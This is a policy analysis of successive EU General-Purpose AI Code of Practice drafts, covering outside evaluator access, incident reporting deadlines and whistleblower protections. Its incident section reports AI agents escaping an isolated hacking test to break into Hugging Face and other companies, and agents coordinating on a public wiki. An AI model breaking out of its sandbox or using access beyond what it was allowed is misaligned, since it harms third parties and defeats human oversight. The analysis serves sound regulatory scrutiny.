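The objection to "non-restrictive" access had some merit, because a company should not have to remove its safeguards on biological weapons for every applicant who claims to be a scientist. But the draft did not require this, since it also called for secure access, rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse. The complaint about engineers and computing budgets applies less well to Measure 16.2. The second draft's promise of time and resources for assessors was in its measure on testing before release, and Measure 16.2 mentioned computing power only as a possible bounty reward.

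The third draft, in March 2025, no longer had KPIs, but Measure II.11.2 still covered outside assessment after release, and the draft protected outside researchers from retaliation. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the Chairs to make this assessment optional, arguing that qualified assessors are scarce and the science of testing is young. It suggested circumstances in which the Code should at least encourage outside assessment before release, but none for assessment afterwards.

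That argument is weaker after release. A company that can't find a qualified evaluator before launch may have to wait or accept more uncertainty. Research on a released model doesn't delay anything, and a young science needs more people to try out its methods.

### What the final text promises

The Chairs kept the duty and moved it to Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model's risks once it is on the market. According to Samwald and colleagues, signatories "will provide an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access" to:

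- the most capable versions on the market with regard to the systemic risk in question
- those versions' chains of thought, if available
- the corresponding versions with the fewest safety mitigations for that risk, and their chains of thought, as available

The last item is much broader than the second draft's "deployed models" because it includes any "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse requests.

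The word "free" settles part of the dispute over resources, because a company that gives free API access also pays for the computing power used to run the researcher's queries. The measure does not promise engineering support, and companies and researchers could still disagree over how many queries count as "adequate" access.

The company also chooses the researchers. It must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, but it writes them itself and can set stricter ones for the version without safeguards. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, a national regulator decides which researchers qualify for data from very large platforms. A company that picks its own researchers could favour friendly ones without breaking any explicit rule in Measure 3.5, though a rejected applicant can at least cite the published criteria.

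| Second draft, including its KPIs | Final text |
|---|---|
| Access within 30 days of a request | No deadline |
| "Non-restrictive" access to deployed models | "Adequate free access", including to versions with fewer safeguards |
| Publication after 60 days' notice | The company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days |
| Protection from "legal or financial consequences" | No "legal or technical retaliation", on five conditions |
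| All independent results in the Model Report | The Model Report must include available reports from evaluators under the separate duty in Appendix 3.5 |
| A KPI on bug bounties | Bug bounties are one example of a monitoring method |

Losing the deadline for access matters most to researchers with short grants or fixed-term contracts. A company can take eight months to answer a request without missing any date in the Code, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one the researcher wanted to study. The AI Office could still say that access this slow was not "adequate".

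The rule on publication became stricter for companies, with the waiting period cut from 60 calendar days to 30 business days. If a researcher reports a flaw on 5 October 2026, the period ends on 16 November, ignoring public holidays, instead of 4 December. A company can ask for longer only if this is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The exception is reasonable for a method that reliably makes a model help with a biological weapon. But the measure sets no maximum delay and doesn't say who decides whether the exception applies, so a company could also use it to hold back an embarrassing result.

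### How far the safe harbour reaches

The final text does not use the phrase "safe harbour", but it contains one. Signatories will not retaliate against the evaluators, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing their findings. "Technical" retaliation would naturally include closing an account, so this covers the gap in the December KPI. The protection applies as long as the evaluators:

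- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly permits it
- do not intentionally access, modify or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law, and if they do access such data, collect only what is necessary, do not spread it and delete it as soon as legally feasible
- do not intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety or security
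- do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the value chain (disclosing them under policies and timelines agreed beforehand doesn't count as a threat)
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

Most of these conditions would be uncontroversial in any field. The one on public safety could cause trouble, because a company might say that asking a model for weapons instructions is itself a significant risk. The word "intentionally" helps the researcher here. The measure's purpose also helps, since it would make no sense to provide a model version without safeguards and then punish someone for testing what it can do.

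Who counts as an evaluator is less clear. The promise protects "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the company has accepted. A student who finds a serious flaw through an ordinary paid account, without applying, may have no protection. Longpre and colleagues had wanted to cover good-faith research in general, including work by people no company would have picked. A regulator could read the promise more broadly in light of its purpose, but a student deciding whether to run the experiment can't count on that.

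Measure 3.5 also ties access to the systemic risks that the company has identified. A group that wants to test for discrimination cannot claim access for that purpose if the company decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model. The duty also lapses for any risk on which the model counts as similarly safe or safer. This exemption makes less sense after release than before, because it relies largely on comparing test scores, and one of the main reasons to give researchers access after release is to find what the tests missed.

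Under the measure, companies may access, store or analyse the researchers' evaluation results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train their models on the inputs or outputs without express permission.

### Downloadable weights as access

Under Measure 3.5, a company can also provide access by publishing a model's weights for download, "as appropriate". In some ways this is the best access a researcher can get. Researchers who run the model on their own machines don't depend on an account that someone else could close. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, study its internal workings and repeat an experiment on the same version years later.

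But running a very large model takes expensive hardware, which a well-funded laboratory may have and a children's-rights group almost certainly doesn't. Free access through an API would serve such a group better, yet a company that has released the weights could argue that it has already done enough.

The second draft accepted release under a free and open-source licence as a form of access, but required companies that released only the weights to facilitate research on the model as well. Measure 3.5 of the final text has no such extra duty, so it is less demanding for open-weight providers. In its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face also distinguished between degrees of openness, crediting "the more transparent" open systems with making robust and verifiable research possible. A researcher who has only the weights can't see what was in the training data, for example, and so may be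 unable to tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

Hugging Face also criticised the third draft for discouraging companies from sharing evaluations and related research data, which the previous draft had encouraged larger companies to share. Researchers who can't see how a company ran its tests have to design their own, and may be unable to tell why their results differ from the company's.

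Waiting thirty business days before disclosure also protects the public less when a model's weights are open. The provider of a closed model can use that time to repair it for everyone, but once people have downloaded the weights, a repair reaches only those who install the new version.

### From the measure to a working scheme

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies to adapt. The August 2025 version rewrites Measure 3.5 as promises by an imaginary developer, which gives "an appropriate number" of evaluators free access through an API, on its premises or by open-sourcing the model. It keeps the 30-business-day limit and the conditions for protection from retaliation, but a wording error reverses one of those conditions. Read literally, evaluators lose their protection if they follow the disclosure procedure.

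The August text follows the Code so closely that it doesn't specify how many evaluators would be appropriate, how soon an applicant gets an answer or who in the company decides.

The November 2025 version is more useful on what evaluators need to know. Its section on resources for evaluation teams would have the company disclose whether it had summarised or altered the model's chain of thought, or trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Measure 3.5 provides for access to the chains of thought but not to this background. Without it, a researcher might mistake a tidied-up version for the real one.

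Some signatories had schemes for outside researchers before the Code was finished. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic gave free credits for safety research. These credits reduce the cost of testing a model, but they don't by themselves give researchers a version without safeguards or protect them from a ban. In summer 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that bypassed GPT-5's safeguards on ten biological and chemical questions. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can find serious flaws through a bounty like this, but on these terms it does not meet the Code's commitment on publication, so a signatory needs a separate route for researchers who want to publish.

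Measure 3.5 requires each signatory to publish its selection criteria and disclosure procedure, so outsiders can check part of what it has done, but they can't see how it treats applicants. The AI Office can ask signatories about this, and its first requests for information, in August 2026, included questions about monitoring after release. To judge whether access is "adequate", the Office would need to know how many researchers had applied to each company, how many were given access and how long they waited.

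## Reporting serious incidents and near misses

The duty to report serious incidents doesn't depend on the Code. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

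A company such as Meta, which has not signed the Code, therefore still has to report. Companies also had little room to argue that reporting went beyond the Act, as they had argued about publication. The Chairs read 336 submissions on the second draft and described broad agreement that incident reporting was an important commitment, according to Digital Watch's version of the third draft. The Code still had to specify which events count, how many days a company has to report them, what happens to near misses, and how people outside the company can report.

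Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, such as a chatbot or a hospital's triage software, but Article 55 applies to the company that made the model inside the system. Much of the difficulty with reporting comes from this mismatch.

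### From processes to deadlines

Measure 18 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mostly repeated the Act. Signatories had to set up processes and designate staff to identify, document and report serious incidents and near misses "as far as they originate from" their models. They also had to decide in advance which corrective measures they might take. The Chairs set no deadlines. They asked readers whether the Code should use the Act's definition or a different one, and when a model should count as having indirectly led to an incident.

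Sub-Measure 20.4 of the first draft also required signatories to warn the AI Office before anything happened, if they had "strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise". The second draft, in December, still mentioned such notices in its commitment on notifications, but no measure explained them, and the third draft's commitment left them out. The closest equivalent in the final text is the requirement that a company update its Model Report when its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, so this is a slow way to warn the office.

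Commitment 17 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adopted the Act's definition of a serious incident, unless the AI Office issued other guidance. It still set no deadlines. Whether a delay was "undue" depended on how serious the incident was, whether it was continuing, and whether the AI Office or anyone else could respond to it. The principle is sensible, but it left the company to decide how urgent its own incident was.

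The Chairs also let companies concentrate their detection work on incidents that are "more feasible to identify". They named deaths, harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, and damage to property or the environment, which is everything in the definition except breaches of fundamental-rights law. The omission has a practical reason, since a death is usually noticed, while discrimination may only be visible to someone who compares thousands of decisions. But companies would have to look for discrimination for that same reason, and the Act does not exempt hard-to-detect harms from reporting.

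A company had to report an incident only after confirming that its model was involved. It had to keep its records for at least 12 months. If it had already reported the incident under another law, such as the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, it could send the AI Office the same report.

The third draft changed most of this. The Chairs removed the passage on easily identified incidents after several stakeholders objected to it. Other stakeholders wanted clearer timelines and asked how much evidence should trigger a report. The Chairs adapted Article 73 of the Act, which sets reporting rules for high-risk AI systems. They kept its limits of two, ten and fifteen days in the Code and added a five-day limit for cybersecurity incidents.

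### The deadlines in the final text

Commitment 9 of the final chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, kept nearly all the numbers from March:

| | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Grave physical harm that is not fatal | 10 days | 15 days |
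| Other serious harm to health; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Updates while the incident is unresolved | Every 4 weeks | Every 4 weeks |
| Final report | 60 days after resolution | 60 days after resolution |
| Keeping records | 36 months | 5 years |

The first report must include the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the material that links it to the incident. The company must also describe its response and anything it recommends the authorities do. A root-cause analysis can come later. If the company does not yet know something, it says so in the report and still files on time.

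The deadlines clearly strengthen the text compared with the first two drafts, because a regulator can check a date much more easily than it can argue about what "undue" means. ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI, cited the two-day and fifteen-day limits as examples of specific timelines in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

The final text also lowered the evidence needed for a report. In the second draft, a company reported after confirming its suspicion. In the third, a reasonable suspicion or likelihood was enough for some kinds of harm, but the rule on infrastructure did not mention suspicion. The final text requires a company to report any of these kinds of harm if it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the harm. This matters because proving causation can take months, and the AI Office needs to know about a failing power grid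 before then.

The wording on timing became softer between March and July. The third draft required companies to report "immediately", with the number of days as an outer limit. The final measure omits "immediately", although the commitment above it still requires reporting without undue delay. A company that is certain of the facts on the first day should not wait until the fifteenth, but the third draft made this clearer. Both texts allow later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which neither defines.

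The reporting period for cybersecurity incidents changed too. It used to start when the company learned of the incident, and now it starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The old rule was hard to apply because companies hear about cyberattacks every day and can't report each one in case their model had a part in it. But under the new rule, a company that investigates slowly gets a later deadline.

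The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being "resolved", which the glossary defines as the company having adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and limit the related risks. The company therefore has considerable control over when the final report is due. The four-weekly updates reduce this problem because they continue until then.

### Records from before the incident

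Stakeholders told the Chairs that 12 months was too short a time to keep records. The third draft tripled the period, and the final text extended it to five years from the date of the record or the incident, whichever is later. Some harms take that long to surface. For example, a court case may reveal only years after a death that the person had been using a chatbot.

In recital (j) of the final text, the signatories accept that they need processes to record relevant information before an incident, because information about the events leading up to one is often scattered and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns what happened.

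Suppose a provider deletes its conversation logs after 30 days, and police discover three months after a poisoning that the attacker had used its model. The provider is supposed to describe the inputs and outputs that contributed, and any safeguards that failed. It can't do so without the logs, and it will struggle to repair a safeguard if it doesn't know how the attacker got past it.

This passage is only a recital, but it helps interpret Commitment 9, which requires signatories to track incidents as well as report them. A signatory that routinely destroyed all its records after a week would struggle to show that its processes were "appropriate".

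However, the records most useful to an investigator are often people's private conversations, and keeping all of them for five years would create a risk of its own. The Code does not require this, because the five-year rule covers information gathered under the commitment. Measure 3.5 gives privacy-preserving logging as an example of how to monitor a model. The Chairs let each company decide how much to record about millions of users who have done nothing wrong.

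### Near misses

Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. If an AI agent obtains the passwords to a water company's control system and an engineer happens to notice in time, nobody is harmed, but the AI Office would learn almost as much as from a successful attack. Other companies with similar models could check for the same weakness.

The first draft required companies to report near misses to the AI Office, but the second only encouraged them to. In the third draft, a company that reported a serious incident had to include any known near misses in which a similar incident almost occurred. The final text is looser and requires the company to include patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses".

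A near miss that is not followed by a serious incident therefore needs no incident report. The Code is clearly less strict on this point than it was in November 2024.

The final text does require companies to use near misses internally. Under Measure 1.3, a company must reassess its Framework if near misses involving its own or similar models suggest that the risks from at least one of its models are unacceptable. Measure 2.1 requires it to consider near misses when listing possible risks. Under Measure 7.6, a near miss can also be a reason to update the Model Report if it seriously weakens the argument that the risks are acceptable. The company must send the updated report to the AI Office, so the office should learn of a near miss that serious.

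But the company judges whether the near miss was alarming enough. Measures 1.3 and 2.1 also have a gap for competitors' similar models, because companies have to take near misses at other companies into account but nobody has to disclose them. The AI Office can't pass on near misses that companies haven't reported to it.

A fair argument against compulsory reports of near misses is that the AI Office's small safety unit could not read them all. The final glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", which is broader than the earlier drafts' "close to occurring". Under the final wording, every successful attempt to get dangerous information out of a model might count, and large providers see many of them.

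This justifies defining reportable near misses narrowly, but not leaving them out. The Chairs could have required a report whenever only luck or the last safeguard prevented a serious incident, or a quarterly summary of near misses. Either would have added little work for a company that already has to track near misses for its own risk assessment.

### Which model, and which company?

Suppose a software firm uses another company's model to build a triage assistant for hospitals. The assistant advises a nurse to send a patient home, and the patient dies. The model may have produced a false statement, the firm may have written poor instructions, the hospital's records may have left out an allergy, or more than one of these may have happened.

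The death is a serious incident if the assistant led to it, even indirectly. The model provider's duty to report it depends on whether the model's "involvement" led to the death, but the provider may not know about the death. The hospital knows about the patient, and the software firm has the assistant's instructions. The model provider may have only a record of text passing through its servers, with nothing to indicate that a patient was involved. The ten days start only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they may never start.

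Providers of open-weight models know even less, because other people run the model on their own machines. The Chairs' examples of monitoring, such as watermarks in a model's output, can help in some cases, but these providers will often have to rely on the press and the police to learn of incidents.

The word "indirectly" also leaves unclear how much a model must contribute to an incident before a company has to report it. If a criminal uses a model to write a convincing email, an employee opens the attachment, and the resulting attack shuts down a hospital, the model was one cause among several. The criminal might have written an adequate email without it. In the first draft, the Chairs asked where to draw the line, but none of the later texts defines one. The final text requires more detail and more resources when the incident is more severe or the model is more closely involved, which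 helps a company decide how much to investigate but not whether to report.

Even so, the final wording suits models better than the first draft's, which would have had companies report incidents that "originate from" their models. A provider could have argued that the hospital's incident originated from the triage software, but it would be harder to deny that the model was involved.

The Act's other reporting duty does not close the gap. Article 73 requires the maker of a high-risk system to report to national authorities, but the AI Omnibus has postponed the Act's rules for these systems, so a downstream company may not yet have this duty. If it tells nobody about an incident, the model provider and the AI Office may not find out.

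### Reports from users and other outsiders

People outside the company are often the first to notice an incident. The second and third drafts listed helping these people to report as one example of how a company might detect incidents. The final text made it a duty in Measure 9.1, under which signatories "will" facilitate reports by users, downstream companies and other third parties, to the signatory or to the authorities. Signatories must also search for incidents themselves, for instance in media reports, research papers and incident databases.

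A company fulfils the duty by informing people of direct reporting channels "if available", so it does not have to create any. Incident forms and anonymous channels appear only among the monitoring methods that a company has to consider.

Commitment 9 does not require a company to reply to a user who reports an incident, to explain why it thinks the event was not serious, or to tell the user whether it informed the AI Office. A parent who thinks a chatbot harmed a child might write to the company and never find out whether anyone investigated. The parent could also write to the AI Office, but the company holds the logs that would show what happened. Employees have separate protections as whistleblowers.

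The commitment does not require companies to publish their incident reports either. When an incident becomes public, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported it on time unless the company or the Commission tells them.

### Templates and guidance since the Code

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields for the information the Code requires. The Commission wanted reports to be consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

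The Commission also made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The second and third drafts and the final Code contain the same assurance. It removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against reporting, though a report could still lead the AI Office to ask questions the company would prefer to avoid.

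A form is more useful to a company that has already decided to report than to one that is unsure whether an event is serious enough. In September 2025 the Commission drafted guidance on what counts as serious, but for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* promised clearer definitions and practical examples, and invited comments until 7 November. The draft, which an Italian site published as the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), mentions the duty in Article 55(1)(c) only to exclude it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a briefing by another law firm, points out the same limit.

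Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49), so a model provider could reasonably draw on the guidance to decide what counts as serious harm. The guidance would be less helpful for deciding when a model, rather than a finished system, led to that harm.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. METR's investigation in August found that the agents had been taking a test of their hacking abilities and were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

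Connecting a harm to a model is usually difficult, but it poses little problem here because OpenAI made the model and ran the agents. It is less clear that the event meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, and a website for sharing models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure that suffered irreversible disruption. The event may still qualify in one of two ways. If the agents obtained personal data, they may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The intrusion may also have seriously harmed property, if "property" includes computer systems and the cost of repairing them.

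The Code fits the event much better, because its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". But Article 3(49) has no separate category for cybersecurity, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own terms. A company could therefore argue that it must report a cyberattack only if the attack also caused one of the harms in the Act. The five-day rule would still serve a purpose on that reading, by shortening the deadline for attacks that damage property from fifteen days to five.

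A regulator could answer that the Chairs listed cyberattacks because they meant companies to report them, and that the Code calls for interpretation in light of its purpose. This is the better reading of the Code, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. An attack that exposed no personal data and did little damage might well not be reportable, even if the agents had shown the same abilities.

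OpenAI might also object that a test is not a use of a model on the EU market, particularly if the model was unreleased. Recital 115, which explains the duty, refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model" (European Commission, *Recital 115*), and the Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Both count against the objection, although a court would still have to decide whether Article 55 applies to a model the company had not yet placed on the market.

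If the five-day deadline applies, the dates work out differently under each text:

| Text | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| First and second drafts | No fixed date |
| Third draft | 21 July, if OpenAI learned of the incident on 16 July |
| Final text | 25 July, counting from OpenAI's finding on 20 July |

The third draft would have given OpenAI one day to report after it discovered its agents' role. The final text gave it five. OpenAI's finding that the agents were "likely" responsible was enough to start that period, because the Code does not require certainty. The period would have started earlier if OpenAI's staff already had good reason to suspect the agents. If the only basis for a report was harm to property or a breach of data protection law, the limit would have been fifteen days, making the report due by 4 August.

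Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, had informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* also quotes an official saying that the companies would send more information and that the Commission would consider a more formal follow-up. OpenAI presumably informed the Commission before its own role became public, since Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI made the connection.

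A briefing isn't necessarily a report under Article 55(1)(c). No public record appears to show whether or when OpenAI also filed a formal report on the Hugging Face intrusion, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the deadline.

The Commission has been more open about two other incidents involving OpenAI. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers to share results and hints with one another. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). On 7 September the Commission's spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when it had arrived.

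Later that month, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have had a good reason to report the misuse of a wiki but not RubyGems. Even so, the AI Office considered RubyGems worth following up, so the reporting threshold needs explaining, and the Commission's guidance so far does not explain it.

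Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drew on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) to report that by October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Timing may be part of the difficulty, because the duty to report applied in July but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August. If OpenAI owed a report in July and never filed one, the Commission could argue that the breach continued after that date. It would find it harder to punish a report filed a few days late but still in July.

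## Whistleblower channels and protection from retaliation

Employees may know things about a model that outside testers and regulators don't. For example, an employee may have seen a colleague rerun a test until the score came down, or read a memo in which a manager decided an incident wasn't serious enough to report. The AI Office relies heavily on what companies tell it, so civil society groups wanted the Code to give employees a channel for reporting such problems and to stop companies from retaliating against those who do.

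Abra Ganz works at Pour Demain, and Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports staff at AI companies. Their 2026 paper, *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cites research which found that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5%. These figures may not apply to AI, because accountants know what fraud looks like and nobody has much experience of recognising a dangerous model. But that inexperience also makes insiders more valuable, because a regulator is even less likely to spot the problem alone.

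### The Directive and Article 87

The EU already had a whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, which requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Koch explain the directive in a guide for potential whistleblowers.

The Directive covers employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. Whistleblowers are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it showed a breach.

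An organisation with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel run by an impartial person or department, which has to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A whistleblower can also report to a public authority without trying the internal channel first. If a whistleblower goes to the press, the Directive protects them only in certain cases, for example if earlier reports led to no proper action or if the public is in imminent danger.

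The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, lower pay, harassment and reputational damage, among other things. If a dispute reaches court, the employer must prove that its action had nothing to do with the report. This matters because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone, and the employee rarely has the emails that would disprove it.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*. Koivula and Koch say this takes effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties of general-purpose model providers began. From then on, the Directive should protect an employee who reports that a company is breaching Article 55 by poorly protecting its model against theft.

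That protection still depends on national law. By July 2025 every member state had adopted a law to implement the Directive, but the Commission had found in 2024 that several of these laws needed improvement, including on retaliation. Koivula and Koch also warned that some countries might be late in adding the AI Act to their laws.

### From a channel to an indicator

Measure 19 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* committed signatories to "implement whistleblowing channels" and to give "appropriate whistleblowing protections to covered persons and activities". The Chairs did not say who was covered or which protections were appropriate. The only specific duty was to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for whistleblowers, once the mailbox was working. The Chairs asked readers which parts of the EU's Whistleblower Directive the Code should highlight or clarify, and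 whether systemic risk required anything more.

Commitment 18 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mostly repeated the Directive. It listed the secure internal channel, the seven-day and three-month deadlines, the need for confidentiality and the ban on retaliation. It applied to signatories with more than 50 employees, and the Chairs encouraged smaller ones to adopt a reduced version. (A company with exactly 50 fell into neither group, although the Directive covers it.)

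The proposed KPIs went further than the Directive. Companies would provide a dedicated, anonymous internal channel for concerns about models with systemic risk, raise staff awareness at least once a year, and record how quickly they responded to reports. They would also have a written policy explaining the limits of an employee's protection in different jurisdictions. A separate documentation measure required evidence that the policy existed and that staff knew about it.

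In March 2025, the Chairs replaced all this with one sentence. Under Commitment II.13 of the third draft, signatories would not retaliate against "any worker providing information about systemic risks" to the AI Office or, as appropriate, to national authorities. They would also tell workers every year about the AI Office mailbox, if one existed.

The Ada Lovelace Institute described the whistleblower protections as "seemingly stripped back". It was right about the procedures, since the internal channels, deadlines and KPIs were gone. But the remaining promise was wider than the one in December's second draft. It protected "any worker", not just the people whom the Directive covers, and it applied to reports of information about a systemic risk whether or not the company had broken a law.

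The final text no longer has a separate commitment on whistleblowing. The subject moved to Measure 8.3, under which signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture". They must also take "appropriate measures" to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks "take a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. After this, Samwald and colleagues list seven "examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture", joined by "and/or". The last two concern whistleblowers:

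- "annually informing workers of the Signatory's whistleblower protection policy" and making the policy readily available to them, for instance on the company's website
- "not retaliating in any form" against a person who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe

| Text | Reporting channels inside the company | Retaliation | Telling staff about the AI Office's channel |
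|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Required, without detail | "Appropriate" protections for covered persons | Required for employees |
| Second draft | The Directive's rules, with an anonymous channel as a KPI | The Directive's ban | Required for covered persons |
| Third draft | Not mentioned in the commitment | Banned for any worker who informs the authorities about systemic risks | Required every year |
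| Final text | Their active use is an example of an indicator | Its absence is an example of an indicator | Not mentioned in Measure 8.3 |

### What the final wording adds to the Directive

Measure 8.3 goes beyond the Directive by requiring signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and it covers their staff everywhere. But it does not require any particular step for whistleblowers. A company that never told its workers about a whistleblower policy could point instead to its staff surveys or its managers' speeches about safety, which are also on the measure's list.

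Between March and July, the Chairs dropped the promise not to retaliate as a commitment, but kept it as an example indicator and described it in more detail. The indicator lists termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments as forms of retaliation. It also refers to "publishing" information, which might cover someone who speaks to a newspaper. But the rest of the phrase mentions only the "competent authorities", so a company would probably read it more narrowly.

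The examples still have some legal value. A company that dismissed a researcher for contacting the AI Office would struggle to argue that its risk culture was healthy, because the Code treats the absence of retaliation as a sign of a healthy culture. The AI Office could argue that the dismissal showed an unhealthy culture, but it would have to assess the culture as a whole. Under the third draft, it would only have had to show that the company had retaliated.

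The AI Office could learn more from two other indicators than from the old procedural rules. The first is whether anonymous surveys find that staff know how to raise concerns and are comfortable doing so. The second is whether workers use the internal channels and the company acts on their reports. A company can comply with a rule requiring a hotline by setting up one that nobody trusts, but it would be harder to get good survey results that way. If the Chairs had required such a survey, this part of the final text might have been stronger than the second draft.

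All three drafts included a duty to tell staff about the AI Office's whistleblower channel, if one existed. Measure 8.3 of the final text omits this duty. The AI Office opened its channel four months after the Chairs published that text.

Under Recital (d), Measure 8.3 is "without prejudice to any obligations arising from Directive (EU) 2019/1937". The measure's soft wording therefore does not excuse a signatory from its duties under the Directive.

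### Was the Directive enough?

The recital also suggests the likely reason for the change, which is that the Code does not need to repeat a Directive that already binds companies. A summary can also cause problems when 27 national laws differ in their details, and in December the Chairs had to add that their summary was incomplete and left national law unaffected. Articles 53 and 55, which the Code is meant to elaborate, also contain nothing about whistleblowers.

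This is a good argument against most of the second draft's Commitment 18. Its weakness is that national authorities and courts, not the AI Office, enforce the whistleblower laws. A commitment in the Code would at least have given the AI Office a clear reason to ask companies about their channels. The argument is much weaker against the third draft's single sentence, which covered people and reports that the Directive may not cover.

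The largest gap concerns staff outside the EU. According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive protects people whose professional relationship is governed by EU law, whatever their citizenship. Someone who works abroad under an EU contract qualifies, but an American employee with an American contract generally doesn't. Many of the people who train and test the most capable models are in that position. The EU can't easily rewrite employment law in California, but the Code was a natural place for companies to promise the AI Office that they won't punish any of their workers, wherever they are.

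Because the code is voluntary, an employee could not have sued her employer for breaking such a promise. She therefore could not have used it to recover her job or back pay. The AI Office could have held the breach against the company, which might have deterred retaliation but would not have compensated anyone for it.

The case for protecting people who report risks that break no law is weaker in Europe than in the United States. Ganz and Koch point out that many American laws protect only people who report a violation, which does little to help when no law governs the danger. They would rather protect reports of dangers to public health and safety, as New York does. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger". In the EU, Article 55 already requires providers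 to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so an employee who thinks her company is ignoring one can usually report this as a suspected breach.

Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model before release. Breaking a promise in the Code also isn't the same as breaking the Act, so an employee may know that her company did the first without knowing whether it did the second. She may still have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the Act, but she would need a lawyer to tell her. Under the third draft, she would only have had to decide whether her information was about a systemic risk.

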